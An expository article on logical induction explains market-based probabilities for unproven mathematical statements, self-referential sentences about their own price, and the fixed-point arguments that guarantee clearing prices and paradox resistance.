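# Self-reference in market-based probability assignment and logical induction

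## Prices as probabilities, and sentences that mention them

Logical induction, introduced in 2016 by five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the price of the share is the statement's probability. Some of the statements are about the market's own prices, and a few are about their own price, so whether a share pays out depends on what it costs. The same thing can happen outside logic, when a contract pays according to its own market price or when betting odds help bring about the event being bet on. The main question is what price, if any, such a contract can sensibly have.

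### Uncertainty about what is provable

Probability theory handles uncertainty about an unseen coin toss well, but handles uncertainty about the result of a long, unperformed calculation badly. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. Let φ be the claim that this digit is a 7. Someone who has not computed the digit, and has no quick way of guessing it, would give φ a probability of about one in ten. The axioms of probability forbid this, because they require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, arithmetic proves φ, and therefore also proves "if 1+1=2, then φ". The person must then be at least as sure of φ as she is that 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applied to the negation of φ forces her probability for φ down to 0.

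*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 1967; reprinted 2012) takes up a complaint from the statistician L. J. Savage that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit first to comply with the theory of personal probability, even if the computing cost more than the prize. *Embedded Agency* (2019) states the general point as "A Bayesian knows the consequences of all of its beliefs", and uses the term logical uncertainty for doubt about those consequences.

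Dropping the offending axiom is awkward because the axioms have a well-known defence. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose a person money whatever happens, even though her stated probabilities oblige her to accept each one. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who breaks the axioms is open to a Dutch book. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, traces the demand for omniscience to the words "whatever happens". These words must range over some set of possible worlds, and the argument yields the axioms only if every world in that set is logically possible. A student who has just learned truth tables may reasonably be unsure whether (((p → q) → p) → p) is a tautology while she fills in the rows, yet a bookmaker who knows that it is one can take her money.

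Hacking's remedy, which Pettigrew develops, is to judge the bets by a wider set of worlds that includes every world the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. Until she calculates the digit of π, that set includes worlds where it is a 7 and worlds where it is a 3, and her bets show that she is irrational only if they lose in every world in the set. This seems right but incomplete. Garrabrant and colleagues object to proposals of this kind because relaxing the axiom until somebody proves the implication leaves open which probability to assign in the meantime.

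### The market

"Logical Induction" starts from a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. On each day n, a price list gives every sentence φ of the language a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 dollar. A share of φ is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. If the price is 0.5, the reasoner behind the list will buy or sell shares of φ at 50 cents that day. A computer program produces the lists one after another, and the sequence P₁, P₂, … is the market.

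A deductive process, which is a slow theorem-prover, runs alongside the market. By day n it has output a finite set of sentences Dₙ, and it never removes any. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The goal is for prices to be high on sentences before the process proves them and low on sentences before it refutes them.

Traders test the reasoner's prices. A trader has a trading strategy for each day, which is a rule that converts the prices up to and including that day's into buy and sell orders. For example, a strategy might compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. The reasoner takes the other side of every order at the listed price, so each trade has zero net value at that day's prices. A trader profits only if later theorems show that the prices were wrong.

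To define "ahead", the definition has to value shares in sentences whose truth nobody knows yet, and it does this using worlds. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". In each plausible world, the trader's net worth is her cash plus a dollar for every share she has bought in a sentence that is true in that world, minus a dollar for every such share she has sold. A plausible world can be mathematically impossible. For example, until the theorem-prover has proved enough to rule it out, a world can make the 87,653rd digit of π both a 7 and a 3. As the prover produces more theorems, it rules out more worlds, and the range of plausible net worths narrows. This is very close to Hacking's idea, except that a mechanical prover, rather than a person's insight and experience, determines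 which worlds remain.

A trader exploits the market if the set of these plausible net worths, over all days and all worlds surviving on each day, is bounded below but not above. Suppose the market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem-prover proves the sentence on day 10. By day 9 she has spent 4.50 dollars, and in the worst surviving world her shares are worth nothing. On day 10 she has spent 5 dollars, and her ten shares are worth 10 dollars in every surviving world. Each later day adds another 50 cents to her net worth. Her plausible net worth never falls below −4.50 dollars and has no upper limit, so she exploits the market.

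The definition requires a lower bound on her net worth so that gambling does not count. If she had kept buying, at the same price, a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false would both remain possible forever. Her net worth would rise without limit in the former and fall without limit in the latter.

A trader can profit from shares that never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two sentences φ and ψ, neither of which is provable, although "φ or ψ" is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of the two sentences is true in every surviving world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in all of them, even though no proof will ever settle which sentence is true.

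A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to write out its strategy for day n grows at most as a polynomial in n. A market that satisfies the criterion is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

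The criterion weakens the Dutch book condition in two ways. It requires protection only against bookmakers with limited computing power, and it allows any bounded loss. Because bounded losses are allowed, the criterion constrains prices only in the long run. A logical inductor may post absurd prices for its first million days, as long as it corrects them afterwards.

Suppose the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents. A trader could wait for the proof to appear and then buy a share every day at a sure profit of about 10 cents. A logical inductor cannot be exploited this way, so the price must approach 1 dollar. "Logical Induction", by Garrabrant and colleagues, uses similar arguments to show that every price converges and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. This is the paper's justification for reading prices as probabilities. The price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" tends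 to 10 cents as n grows, if the digits are hard to predict by any efficient method. The probability axioms alone would not allow a probability of one in ten here, because they require each such sentence to have probability 0 or 1. None of this is of practical use at present, since the bounds on how fast the prices improve are poor, and the paper describes its algorithm as "ultimately impractical".

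### A sentence about its own price

The sentences on the market can mention the market itself, because a program produces the price lists and arithmetic can describe programs. For every computable function g there is a formula of arithmetic that holds of n and y exactly when g(n) = y, and the axioms prove the right answer for each n. Writing the formula requires only the definition of g, so a sentence such as "the price of φ on day 1,000 is below 50 cents" can go on sale on day 1, when nobody has run the program that far. Logicians who study knowledge and belief often add a special symbol for "the agent believes that". Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the theory, point out that they need no such symbol because ordinary arithmetic can already express statements about the agent's beliefs.

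Constructing a sentence about its *own* price also requires the diagonal lemma. The lemma, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), is that for every formula A(x) there is a sentence ψ such that the theory proves "ψ if and only if A(⟨ψ⟩)", where ⟨ψ⟩ is a code number that stands for ψ. So whatever property A expresses, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property itself.

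The proof is short and relies on substitution, the operation of putting a number into the gap in a formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* explains. Substitution is purely mechanical, as is the matching operation on code numbers, so arithmetic can describe that operation.

1. Let A(x) be "on day n, the sentence with code number x costs less than 50 cents".
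2. Let d be the function that takes the code number of a formula with a gap, puts that same number into the gap, and returns the code number of the result.
3. Let B(x) be the formula A(d(x)), and let b be the code number of B.
4. Let χ be the sentence B(b).

By construction, χ is equivalent to the claim that the sentence with code number d(b) costs less than 50 cents. That sentence is B with b in its gap, which is χ itself. *Diagonalization and the Diagonal Lemma* (2012) uses Q, a very weak system of arithmetic, so the construction doesn't need strong axioms.

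χ contains instructions for a calculation whose result is χ's own code number, not the word "this". For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such sentences are not strictly self-referential, though mathematically they behave as if they were.

The result is the paradoxical sentence with threshold one half. For each day n there is a sentence χₙ for which the axioms prove:

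χₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(χₙ) < 1/2.

The paradoxical sentence χₙ resembles the liar, "This sentence is not true", but doesn't lead to a contradiction. Alfred Tarski used the liar's contradiction to show that no consistent theory that includes arithmetic can contain a predicate for its own truth that makes "φ" and "φ is true" equivalent for every φ. The liar therefore cannot be written in arithmetic, but χₙ can, because a program can compute prices but not truth. Once day n has passed, anyone with enough computing power can run the pricing program, compare the result with one half, and know whether χₙ was true. The theorem-prover will eventually prove or disprove χₙ too.

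The difficulty falls entirely on whoever has to set the price. Suppose χₙ costs p on day n.

- If p < 1/2, then χₙ is true and a share pays 1 dollar. The price was too low, by more than 50 cents.
- If p ≥ 1/2, then χₙ is false and a share pays nothing. The price was too high, by at least 50 cents.

Any price for χₙ is wrong by at least 50 cents. That alone is not a flaw, since a price of 10 cents on the claim about the digit of π must also be wrong, by either 10 cents or 90. The difference is that traders can tell from the price of χₙ whether it is too high or too low, but they can't tell this for the digit of π without a lot of computation.

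The existence theorem for logical inductors holds because Garrabrant and colleagues restrict trading strategies to rules that respond continuously to price. Without this restriction, a trader could buy one share of χₙ if it costs less than 50 cents and otherwise sell one, wait for the theorem-prover to reach the answer, and then do the same with the sentence for a later day. She would never have more than 50 cents at risk and would gain at least 50 cents each time, so she would exploit every market, and no logical inductor could exist.

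### Two circles

Two different circles meet in χ, and it is easy to run them together.

One circularity is between orders and prices. The market-maker, the procedure that sets each day's prices, uses the traders' strategies to set them, but those strategies take the same day's prices as an input. A trader may want to buy at 9 cents and sell at 11, so her order depends on the price that the market-maker needs her order to set. This circularity arises even when the sentence being priced does not refer to itself, so it affects the digit of π and "1+1=2" as well as χ. To escape it, the market-maker needs a price at which buying and selling balance.

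The other circle is between price and payout. A payout function f gives the amount f(p) that a share pays when its price is p. For the digit of π, f is constant because bids don't affect π. The share pays 1 dollar at every price or nothing at every price. For χ, f(p) is 1 when p is below one half and 0 otherwise. An exactly correct price would be a fixed point of f, a price p for which f(p) = p, so that the share pays exactly what it cost. χ's payout function has no fixed point, because the payout is above the price when p is below one half and below the price otherwise.

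This circle can arise without traders. Someone alone who must write down a probability for the claim "the number on this sheet is below one half" faces it too. Escaping one circle does not necessarily mean escaping the other. If buying and selling orders for χ balanced at some price, the market-maker would carry no risk, but each share would still turn out to be worth either a dollar or nothing, at least 50 cents more or less than its buyer paid.

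The circular dependence between price and payout does not require the diagonal lemma. An exchange could list a contract that pays 1 dollar if its own closing price today is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. This contract has the same payout function as χ. The theorem-prover settles χ, meaning that it determines what χ pays, while a clerk could settle the exchange's contract from a record of closing prices.

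## Continuous trading strategies and prices that clear the market

Every day, the market-maker must set a price for every traded sentence, even though the traders' orders depend on the prices it sets. It can do this if the orders change continuously with prices. The paradoxical sentence χ illustrates the problem that can arise when an order jumps.

### An order that jumps

Suppose again that a trader buys one share of χ whenever it costs less than 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. No price clears the market, because clearing requires her order to be zero and she always buys or sells one share.

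Prices of zero and one dollar need a separate check because the market-maker can fill some orders at those prices without risk. A share pays at most a dollar, so nobody gains by buying one at that price or by selling one for nothing. But this trader sells at a dollar and buys at zero, so the market-maker would still take on risk by filling its orders at either price.

Other traders may not help either. If someone else buys 0.3 of a share at every price, the combined order is 1.3 shares below 50 cents and −0.7 shares from 50 cents up, so it is still never zero. A trader who took the opposite side of each of her trades would clear the market at every price, but he would lose at least 50 cents on each new χ. He would eventually go broke, however much he started with, and the market would again have no clearing price.

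*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, an online essay, uses the same mirror to describe logical inductors in general. The rest of the market holds the exact opposite of whatever a trader T holds, so all positions add up to zero. This works at any prices until the mirror runs out of money, which happens if T exploits the market. If T can't exploit the market, T's gains are bounded, and a mirror with enough money can keep trading forever. A reader commented under the essay that the original construction has no such opposing trader. There, the market-maker itself takes the other side, so it has to find prices at which doing so is safe.

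### A language without jumps

Garrabrant and colleagues rule out jumps by restricting the language in which traders write their strategies. The number of shares that a trader orders must be an *expressible feature*, which is a formula built from these ingredients:

- the prices of sentences on any day up to and including today
- rational numbers
- addition and multiplication
- the maximum of two quantities
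- the "safe reciprocal" 1/max(1, x).

Every ingredient is continuous, and these ways of combining them preserve continuity, so every formula in the language is continuous. Ordinary division is absent because 1/x grows without bound as x approaches 0 from above. Several other operations can be built from the ingredients. For example, the minimum of x and y is −max(−x, −y), and a trader can divide by any quantity that stays above some fixed positive number. Garrabrant and colleagues call their choice of ingredients somewhat arbitrary. The formulas have to be continuous and quick to write down, and the language has to be rich enough to pick out many kinds of mispricing.

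For example, a trader's order for ψ on day 7 could be max(0, a − b) shares, where a is the price of φ on day 6 and b is the price of ψ on day 7. If φ cost 50 cents and ψ costs 20, she buys 0.3 of a share. If ψ costs at least as much as φ did, she buys nothing.

The language has no "if", so nobody can write "buy if the price is below 50 cents". The substitute is the *continuous threshold indicator*. For a positive rational number δ, it is defined as follows:

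Ind_δ(x > y) = 0 if x ≤ y
Ind_δ(x > y) = (x − y)/δ if y < x ≤ y + δ
Ind_δ(x > y) = 1 if x > y + δ

The indicator for x > y rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from y to y + δ, whereas a sharp test would jump from 0 to 1 at y. It is 0 whenever x is not above y, so it never gives a false positive, but it is below 1 when x exceeds y by less than δ. For example, with δ = 0.02 and a threshold of 50 cents, the indicator is 1/2 at a price of 51 cents.

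The continuity restriction applies only to how orders depend on prices. Before trading, a trader may run any polynomial-time program, and her formula may change abruptly with the result. For example, she may order nothing until her program finds a proof of φ, and then order ten shares a day at any price. The language also requires orders to depend continuously on past prices. The existence of a clearing price requires continuity only in today's prices, because past prices are already fixed when the market-maker starts work.

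### Two traders and one price

Trader A is a gradual version of the trader who jumps. Her order for χ at price p is Ind_0.02(p < 0.5) − Ind_0.02(p > 0.5). This equals (0.5 − p)/0.02 shares, capped at plus or minus 1. She buys a full share at 48 cents or less and sells a full share at 52 cents or more, and her order slides from one to the other in between. Trader B buys 0.3 of a share at every price. Their orders balance when

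(0.5 − p)/0.02 + 0.3 = 0, so p = 0.506.

At 50.6 cents, A sells 0.3 of a share, B buys 0.3, and the market-maker holds nothing. The price is not below 50 cents, so χ is false and the shares pay nothing. B has paid 0.3 × 50.6 = 15.18 cents and loses all of it to A.

If A uses a ramp of width 0.002 instead, the clearing price moves to 50.06 cents and B loses 15.02 cents. For any ramp width δ, the price is 0.5 + 0.3δ, so making the ramp ten times steeper brings the price ten times closer to the threshold but barely changes B's loss, which approaches 15 cents from above.

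B would do no better by selling. If he sells 0.3 of a share at every price, A's original ramp gives a clearing price of 49.4 cents, and χ is true. B receives 14.82 cents but must pay out 30 cents, so he again loses 15.18 cents. A constant order pushes the price to whichever side of the threshold makes that order lose money.

Orders don't always balance. Suppose B buys 1.5 shares at every price. A never sells more than one share, so demand always exceeds supply by at least half a share, and the price rises to the maximum of $1. B pays $1.50 for worthless shares, with $1 going to A and 50 cents to the market-maker. The market-maker was never at risk, because it sold its half share at $1 per share, the most a share can be worth.

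Continuous strategies can also have many clearing prices. Suppose two traders behave like A, except that one has her threshold at 30 cents and the other at 70. At any price from 32 to 68 cents, one of them sells a full share and the other buys it. Every price in that range clears the market, and the traders' orders give no reason to choose one over another.

### The market-maker's proof

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that safe prices always exist by defining a function that adjusts prices. For a single sentence, with T(p) as the trader's order at price p, the function is

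fix(p) = max(0, min(1, p + T(p))).

The price adjustment function adds the trader's order to the price and then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding shares to dollars is odd. Rice, in *Logical inductor construction*, a set of working notes on the proof, explains the sum as a step in a trial-and-error search. The market-maker proposes a price, looks at the order, and tries again, raising the price if the trader wants to buy and lowering it if she wants to sell. With steps of constant size, the price could swing back and forth around the right value forever, so the steps should shrink as the order shrinks. The simplest choice is a step equal to the order itself. Rice wonders whether a step of twice the order would create extra fixed points. It would not, because a price strictly between 0 and 1 stays put only if the step is zero, and either step is zero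 only when the order is zero.

Trial and error explains the formula but doesn't reliably find the price. With the ramp of 0.02 and a starting price of 50 cents, A orders nothing and B buys 0.3, so the price rises to 80 cents. At that price A sells a full share, which makes the net order −0.7 and lowers the price to 10 cents. Then both buy, and the price hits the cut-off at 1 dollar. After that it alternates between 30 cents and 1 dollar forever, never reaching 50.6 cents. The proof therefore has to show that a fixed point exists whether or not repeated adjustment would find it.

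The argument is simple for a single sentence. The quantity fix(p) − p is at least 0 at p = 0 and at most 0 at p = 1, so if it is continuous, it equals 0 for some p in [0, 1].

With several sentences, the market-maker can't set each price separately, because a trader's order for φ may depend on the price of ψ. A list of prices for k sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube, with one axis for each sentence. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous function from such a cube to itself has a fixed point. The cut-off at 0 and 1 keeps the adjusted prices inside the cube. The paper requires traders' strategies to be continuous so that the adjustment is continuous too. k is finite because a trader orders only finitely many sentences on a given day, and the market-maker sets all other prices to 0.

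At a fixed point, one of three things holds for each sentence:

- The trader orders nothing.
- The trader buys, and the price is 1 dollar.
- The trader sells, and the price is 0.

If the trader bought at a price below 1, the adjustment would raise that price, so it would not be a fixed point. By the same reasoning, she does not sell at a fixed point where the price is above 0.

It follows that she can't gain. In a world W, a sentence φ has the value W(φ), which is 1 if φ is true there and 0 if it is false. The trader's net gain in that world is the sum, over all sentences, of

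(order for φ) × (W(φ) − price of φ).

If she buys φ, the order is positive and the price is 1, so the bracket is 0 or −1. If she sells φ, the order is negative and the price is 0, so the bracket is 0 or 1. No term in the sum is positive, so her gain is at most zero in every world.

"Every world" here includes worlds that the theorem-prover has already ruled out, and even worlds that break the rules for "and" and "not". The market-maker therefore uses neither logic nor the theorem-prover's output. It sets the price of χ from the orders, exactly as it does for a sentence about a digit of π, so it needs no special treatment for the fact that χ is about its own price.

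Rice asks whether the market-maker could skip Brouwer's theorem and set the price to 1 when the trader buys and 0 when she sells. It can't do this directly, because her order depends on the price. A function that followed this rule would also be discontinuous, so Brouwer's theorem would not apply to it.

The exact fixed point may be irrational, but a price list contains only rational numbers. For example, a trader who orders 1 − 2p² shares stops trading only at p = 1/√2, or about 70.7 cents. On day n, the market-maker therefore posts a rational price list close enough to the fixed point that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Such a list exists because the trader's gain in her best world is at most zero at the fixed point and changes continuously with the prices. It therefore stays below 2⁻ⁿ dollars in some small region around the fixed point, and every such region contains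 rational points. Her total gain over all days is then less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar. Since exploiting the market requires unlimited gains, she does not exploit it.

Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, describes the near miss slightly differently, saying that the trader buys only at prices above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and sells only at prices below 2⁻ⁿ. This is too strict, because the approximation keeps the amount at stake small without forcing the price close to 0 or 1. Suppose the market-maker prices χ at 50.601 cents for A and B, when the exact answer is 50.6. A and B then make a net sale of 0.0005 of a share at a price nowhere near zero. They gain at most about 0.025 cents, which is within the limit up to day 11.

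### From one trader to all of them

The market-maker can handle one trader, but a logical inductor has to withstand every efficiently computable trader. Garrabrant and colleagues combine them all into a single "supertrader" and give its orders to the market-maker.

The procedure first gives each trader a budget of b dollars. If today's order could lose more than she has left in some plausible world, the procedure scales the order down so that it can't. In Rice's illustration, Alice tells someone with 10 dollars that she is about to lose 30, and Bob tells her that she is about to lose 50. She knows that one of them is right but not which, so she must cut her order to 10/50 of its size. In each plausible world the scaling factor is 1/max(1, loss ÷ money left), and the procedure uses the smallest of these factors. The formula is the safe reciprocal from the list of ingredients, so the reduced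 order is still continuous. If a trader's losses had already reached b dollars in some plausible world on an earlier day, she stops trading for good.

The theorem-prover affects prices through these budgets, since the market-maker itself doesn't check which sentences are true. Suppose a trader has been selling shares of a sentence that turns out to be a theorem. Once the prover has eliminated the worlds where the sentence is false, the trader has lost money on those sales in every remaining world. Unless other trades offset the losses, the trader's budget runs down and its orders lose their influence on the price.

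A computer can list the traders by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program fails to write a valid strategy for day n within its limit, that trader orders nothing that day. Trader k joins on day k, so only finitely many are active at once. The supertrader includes every trader at every whole-number budget b, because no one knows in advance how much a good strategy must risk before it profits. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b).

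With these weights, all the budgeted traders together can lose at most 2 dollars. If one of them exploited the market, the supertrader would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most 2 dollars through the others, so its own gains would be unlimited too. But the market-maker keeps the supertrader's gains below 1 dollar. Therefore, no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market.

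### What the search costs

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist but doesn't give a way to find them, so the market-maker searches by brute force. It checks finite lists that assign rational prices to sentences, one at a time, until it finds one that keeps the supertrader's gain within the day's limit. Each check takes finitely many steps, because only the truth values of the traded sentences matter, and k sentences have at most 2ᵏ combinations of truth values.

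Searching through every price list is infeasible even in small cases. With ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰ lists, and the market-maker may have to check each one against 1,024 combinations of truth values. Whole cents also soon become too coarse. For A and B, the price on day 10 has to be within about 0.004 cents of the exact answer. A ramp ten times steeper makes this margin ten times smaller, and every further day halves it.

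Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for the running time and do not place the task in a complexity class. The running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers, and they do not specify that order. They call the runtime "abysmal", and *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* calls the algorithm "extremely slow".

A faster way to find fixed points would not remove another limit. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable function gives the number of days a theorem's price takes to come within a given distance of 1 dollar and stay there. Such a function could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, by searching for a proof while also looking for a day after the computed date on which the price is still too low. The second search would succeed for every unprovable sentence, because its price settles below 1 dollar.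 But no program can decide provability for every sentence, so no such function exists.

### Does continuity exclude the best traders?

A trader with a discontinuous strategy would make at least 50 cents on every χ. The definition of a strategy excludes her because the theorem would fail otherwise, not because she is slow or mistaken, so the continuity requirement can look like a rule invented to keep out the best trader.

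Garrabrant and colleagues offer an interpretation that makes the rule seem natural. A continuous trader is like someone who can read prices only to finite precision, so a small enough price shift doesn't change what she does. This describes people fairly well, but it is a weak justification for the rule in this market, because the day's prices are a finite list of fractions that a program could read exactly.

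A better reply is that the rule excludes very little. The ramp width δ can be any positive rational number, and it can shrink from day to day, for example as 1/n or 2⁻ⁿ on day n. Some allowed trader therefore agrees with the jumping trader except in an arbitrarily narrow interval around the threshold, although the price of χ ends up inside that interval.

Much of this reply depends on the ramps being free to get steeper. Suppose a rule said that no order may change by more than 50 shares per dollar of price change. A's ramp of 0.02 just meets this limit. Her ramp of 0.002 breaks it, because her order then changes by 500 shares per dollar. But she could keep the narrower ramp and trade a tenth as many shares. Exploitation depends only on whether gains are unlimited, and a tenth of an unlimited gain is still unlimited. The cap therefore doesn't change whether a strategy with a fixed ramp can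 exploit the market, and it affects only traders whose ramps keep getting steeper without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient method produces a sequence of trades, each certain to eventually earn at least some fixed fraction of a dollar per share, then the size of those trades against a logical inductor must shrink to zero. This lemma applies to a trader like A when she trades χ, because she buys only below 50 cents and sells only above it, and so earns at least 50 cents a share. If her ramp on day n has width δₙ, the size of her trade is the distance between the price and 50 cents, divided by δₙ, up to one share.

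With a fixed width, the lemma implies only that the price of χ tends to 50 cents, the limit that the paper proves for paradoxical sentences in general. With a width of 2⁻ⁿ, it implies that the price's distance from 50 cents must become tiny even compared with 2⁻ⁿ. A cap on steepness would thus preserve the limit but remove the pressure that makes the price approach it so fast.

### Strategies that jump but leave the threshold open

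Garrabrant and colleagues mention a possible variation on their framework in which strategies are relations instead of functions, so a strategy can attach a range of acceptable orders to one price. The trader who jumps can then still buy one share below 50 cents and sell one above, provided that at exactly 50 cents she accepts any order from buying one share to selling one. On a graph of her orders against price, a vertical line now joins the two levels.

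Brouwer's theorem doesn't cover relations, but a generalisation that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 does. Suppose a rule assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex region, such as a cube, a set of points in the same region. Kakutani's theorem says that some point belongs to its own set, provided the rule meets these conditions:

- No set is empty.
- Each set is convex, so that it contains everything between any two of its members.
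- The graph of the rule is closed, so that it contains all its own limit points.

The original jumping trader fails the condition on limit points. She buys a share at every price just below 50 cents, so the condition requires that buying a share also be one of her acceptable orders at 50 cents, but it isn't. Adding the vertical line fixes this by including that order.

The direct rule that Rice asked about now works. We map each pair of a price list and an order list to a set of such pairs. The set combines every order list the traders accept at those prices with every price list that is worst for them given those orders. The worst price is 1 dollar for a sentence they buy and 0 for a sentence they sell. For a sentence they don't trade, all prices are equally bad. These sets meet Kakutani's conditions, so some pair belongs to its own set. At that pair's prices, the traders accept its orders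 and gain nothing from them in any world.

In the case of χ, B buys 0.3 of a share at every price, and the trader with the vertical line replaces A. The price is then exactly 50 cents, and the market-maker picks a sale of 0.3 of a share from the range of orders the new trader accepts at that price. χ is false, so B loses exactly 15 cents. The two ramps gave prices of 50.6 and 50.06 cents, approaching the 50 cents found here.

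A trader whose order jumps at the threshold no longer controls how much she trades there. Suppose B sells 0.3 of a share at every price instead. The price is again exactly 50 cents, but now A has to buy 0.3 of a share. Since χ is true only if its price is below 50 cents, it is false, and A loses 15 cents to B. With a ramp of 0.02 and the same B, the price was 49.4 cents, χ was true, and A gained 15.18 cents. Continuous traders like the A with the ramp never bet the wrong way on χ.

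The search for prices also becomes harder. With a ramp, the market-maker can accept a price that is slightly off because the imbalance is also slight, but with a jump, such a price can leave a whole share outstanding. The search can still find the threshold exactly if it is a rational number such as 0.5. But if the only trader buys one share when 2p² is less than 1 and sells one when it is greater, her threshold is 1/√2, which is irrational, so every rational price leaves the market-maker with a full share to buy or sell. The market-maker could treat every price within some small distance of the threshold as if it were the threshold, where it can set her order anywhere between buying one share and selling one. This would give it a narrow band of prices at which it can balance the orders, much as a ramp does.

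## Sentences about today's own price

The paradoxical sentence has a clearing price every day if traders' orders are continuous. In the example with traders A and B, that price was 50.6 cents, close to the threshold because A's orders changed direction there. In a logical inductor, the price has to approach the threshold over time, whatever traders the market contains.

### The paradox resistance theorem

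Choose a rational threshold p between 0 and 1. For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence for which the axioms prove

χₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(χₙ) < p.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in every logical inductor, Pₙ(χₙ) tends to p as n grows, a result they call paradox resistance. It concerns the price of χ₁ on day 1, the price of χ₂ on day 2, and so on. The price of any single χₙ moves to 0 or 1 in the long run, after the theorem-prover has decided it.

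The proof describes two traders that would exploit the market if the theorem were false. Let p be 0.8, and suppose χₙ costs less than 70 cents on infinitely many days. One trader starts buying when the price falls below 75 cents and buys a full share at 70 cents or below. Its order is the continuous threshold indicator Ind_0.05(Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.75). Whenever it buys, the price is below 80 cents, so χₙ is true and each share will pay a dollar, for a profit of more than 25 cents.

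She also has to limit her risk while she waits for the money. Until the theorem-prover proves χₙ, it is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds she has lost what she paid. If she kept buying without waiting, these possible losses could grow without limit, and she would not count as exploiting the market. She therefore never holds more than one unsettled share in total, and multiplies each day's order by the unused fraction of that limit. Her net worth then never falls below −75 cents in any plausible world.

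The theorem-prover eventually settles every χₙ, because each day's prices come from a finite computation. (A sentence about the limiting price might never be settled.) Each settlement frees the trader to buy again. If her total purchases were finite, her unsettled holdings would shrink towards zero, and she would buy almost a full share the next time the price fell below 70 cents. Her total purchases are therefore infinite, and so her profits are unlimited.

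Checking whether the prover has settled a sentence may take longer than an efficient trader is allowed. In a related proof, Garrabrant and colleagues limit the number of steps the trader spends on each check and have it treat the sentence as unsettled until a check succeeds. The trader will always detect that it can trade again, though possibly after a delay.

The wait for payment can be very long. A proof that works through a computation is roughly as long as the computation, and the standard prover needs m days to reach a proof of m characters. Suppose that computing the prices for day n takes 2ⁿ steps. A trader who buys on day 10 then waits until about day 1,000 for her dollar. If she buys again that day, the next dollar arrives on a day whose number has about 300 digits. The exploitation argument still works because the definition of exploitation includes no deadline.

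The other trader sells when prices are too high. Suppose χₙ costs more than 90 cents on infinitely many days. The trader starts selling when the price passes 85 cents and sells a full share once it reaches 90. χₙ is false on every day of a sale, so the trader keeps the whole price. Until the prover refutes χₙ, the trader owes a dollar per share in some plausible worlds, but it has already received more than 85 cents per share. It keeps at most one share unsettled at a time, so it risks less than 15 cents.

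The same two strategies work for any threshold p and any fixed distance from it. Since no efficiently computable trader exploits a logical inductor, the price can differ from p by more than that distance on only finitely many days.

The published proof replaces these traders with a general lemma called affine provability induction. The lemma covers bundles of cash and shares whose sizes may depend continuously on the day's prices. If such a bundle is worth exactly b in every world consistent with the axioms, its market price must tend to b. To rule out low prices, Garrabrant and colleagues use the bundle

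Ind_1/n(Pₙ(χₙ) < p) × (1 − χₙ),

where χₙ stands for the value of one share. The bundle is always worth 0, because the indicator is 0 unless the price is below p, and in that case χₙ is true and the bracket is 0. Its price, Ind_1/n(Pₙ(χₙ) < p) × (1 − Pₙ(χₙ)), must therefore tend to 0. If the price of χₙ were below p − ε infinitely often, then on the later of those days the indicator would be 1 and the bracket would be more than 1 − p, so the price of the bundle would not tend to 0.

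### How close the price comes

For an ordinary theorem, a small mistake in the price leaves only a small profit. A buyer at 99 cents makes 1 cent a share. But if the threshold is 80 cents and χₙ costs 79.999 cents, a buyer makes just over 20 cents a share. At 80.001 cents, a seller makes just over 80 cents. The profit per share stays large even when the price is so close to the threshold that traders can hardly respond to the difference.

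Increasingly steep ramps, such as the earlier ones of width 2⁻ⁿ, therefore keep forcing the price closer to p. The widths can follow any efficiently computable sequence.

For each sequence of widths, the price always stays within them after some day. This resembles a rate of convergence, but the theorem puts no bound on when that day comes. A market can satisfy the criterion despite any finite run of absurd prices, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the price on day 1,000 or any other day named in advance.

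### What the market believes about its own prices

Paradoxical sentences are unusual among sentences about prices. Let φ be an ordinary sentence and let ψ be "φ costs more than 70 cents on day n". Garrabrant and colleagues explain that for a single φ and a single n, the price of ψ on day n is not guaranteed to be accurate, because prices may not yet reflect how the two sentences are connected. With a whole sequence of such sentences, one for each day, trading can make prices reflect the connection.

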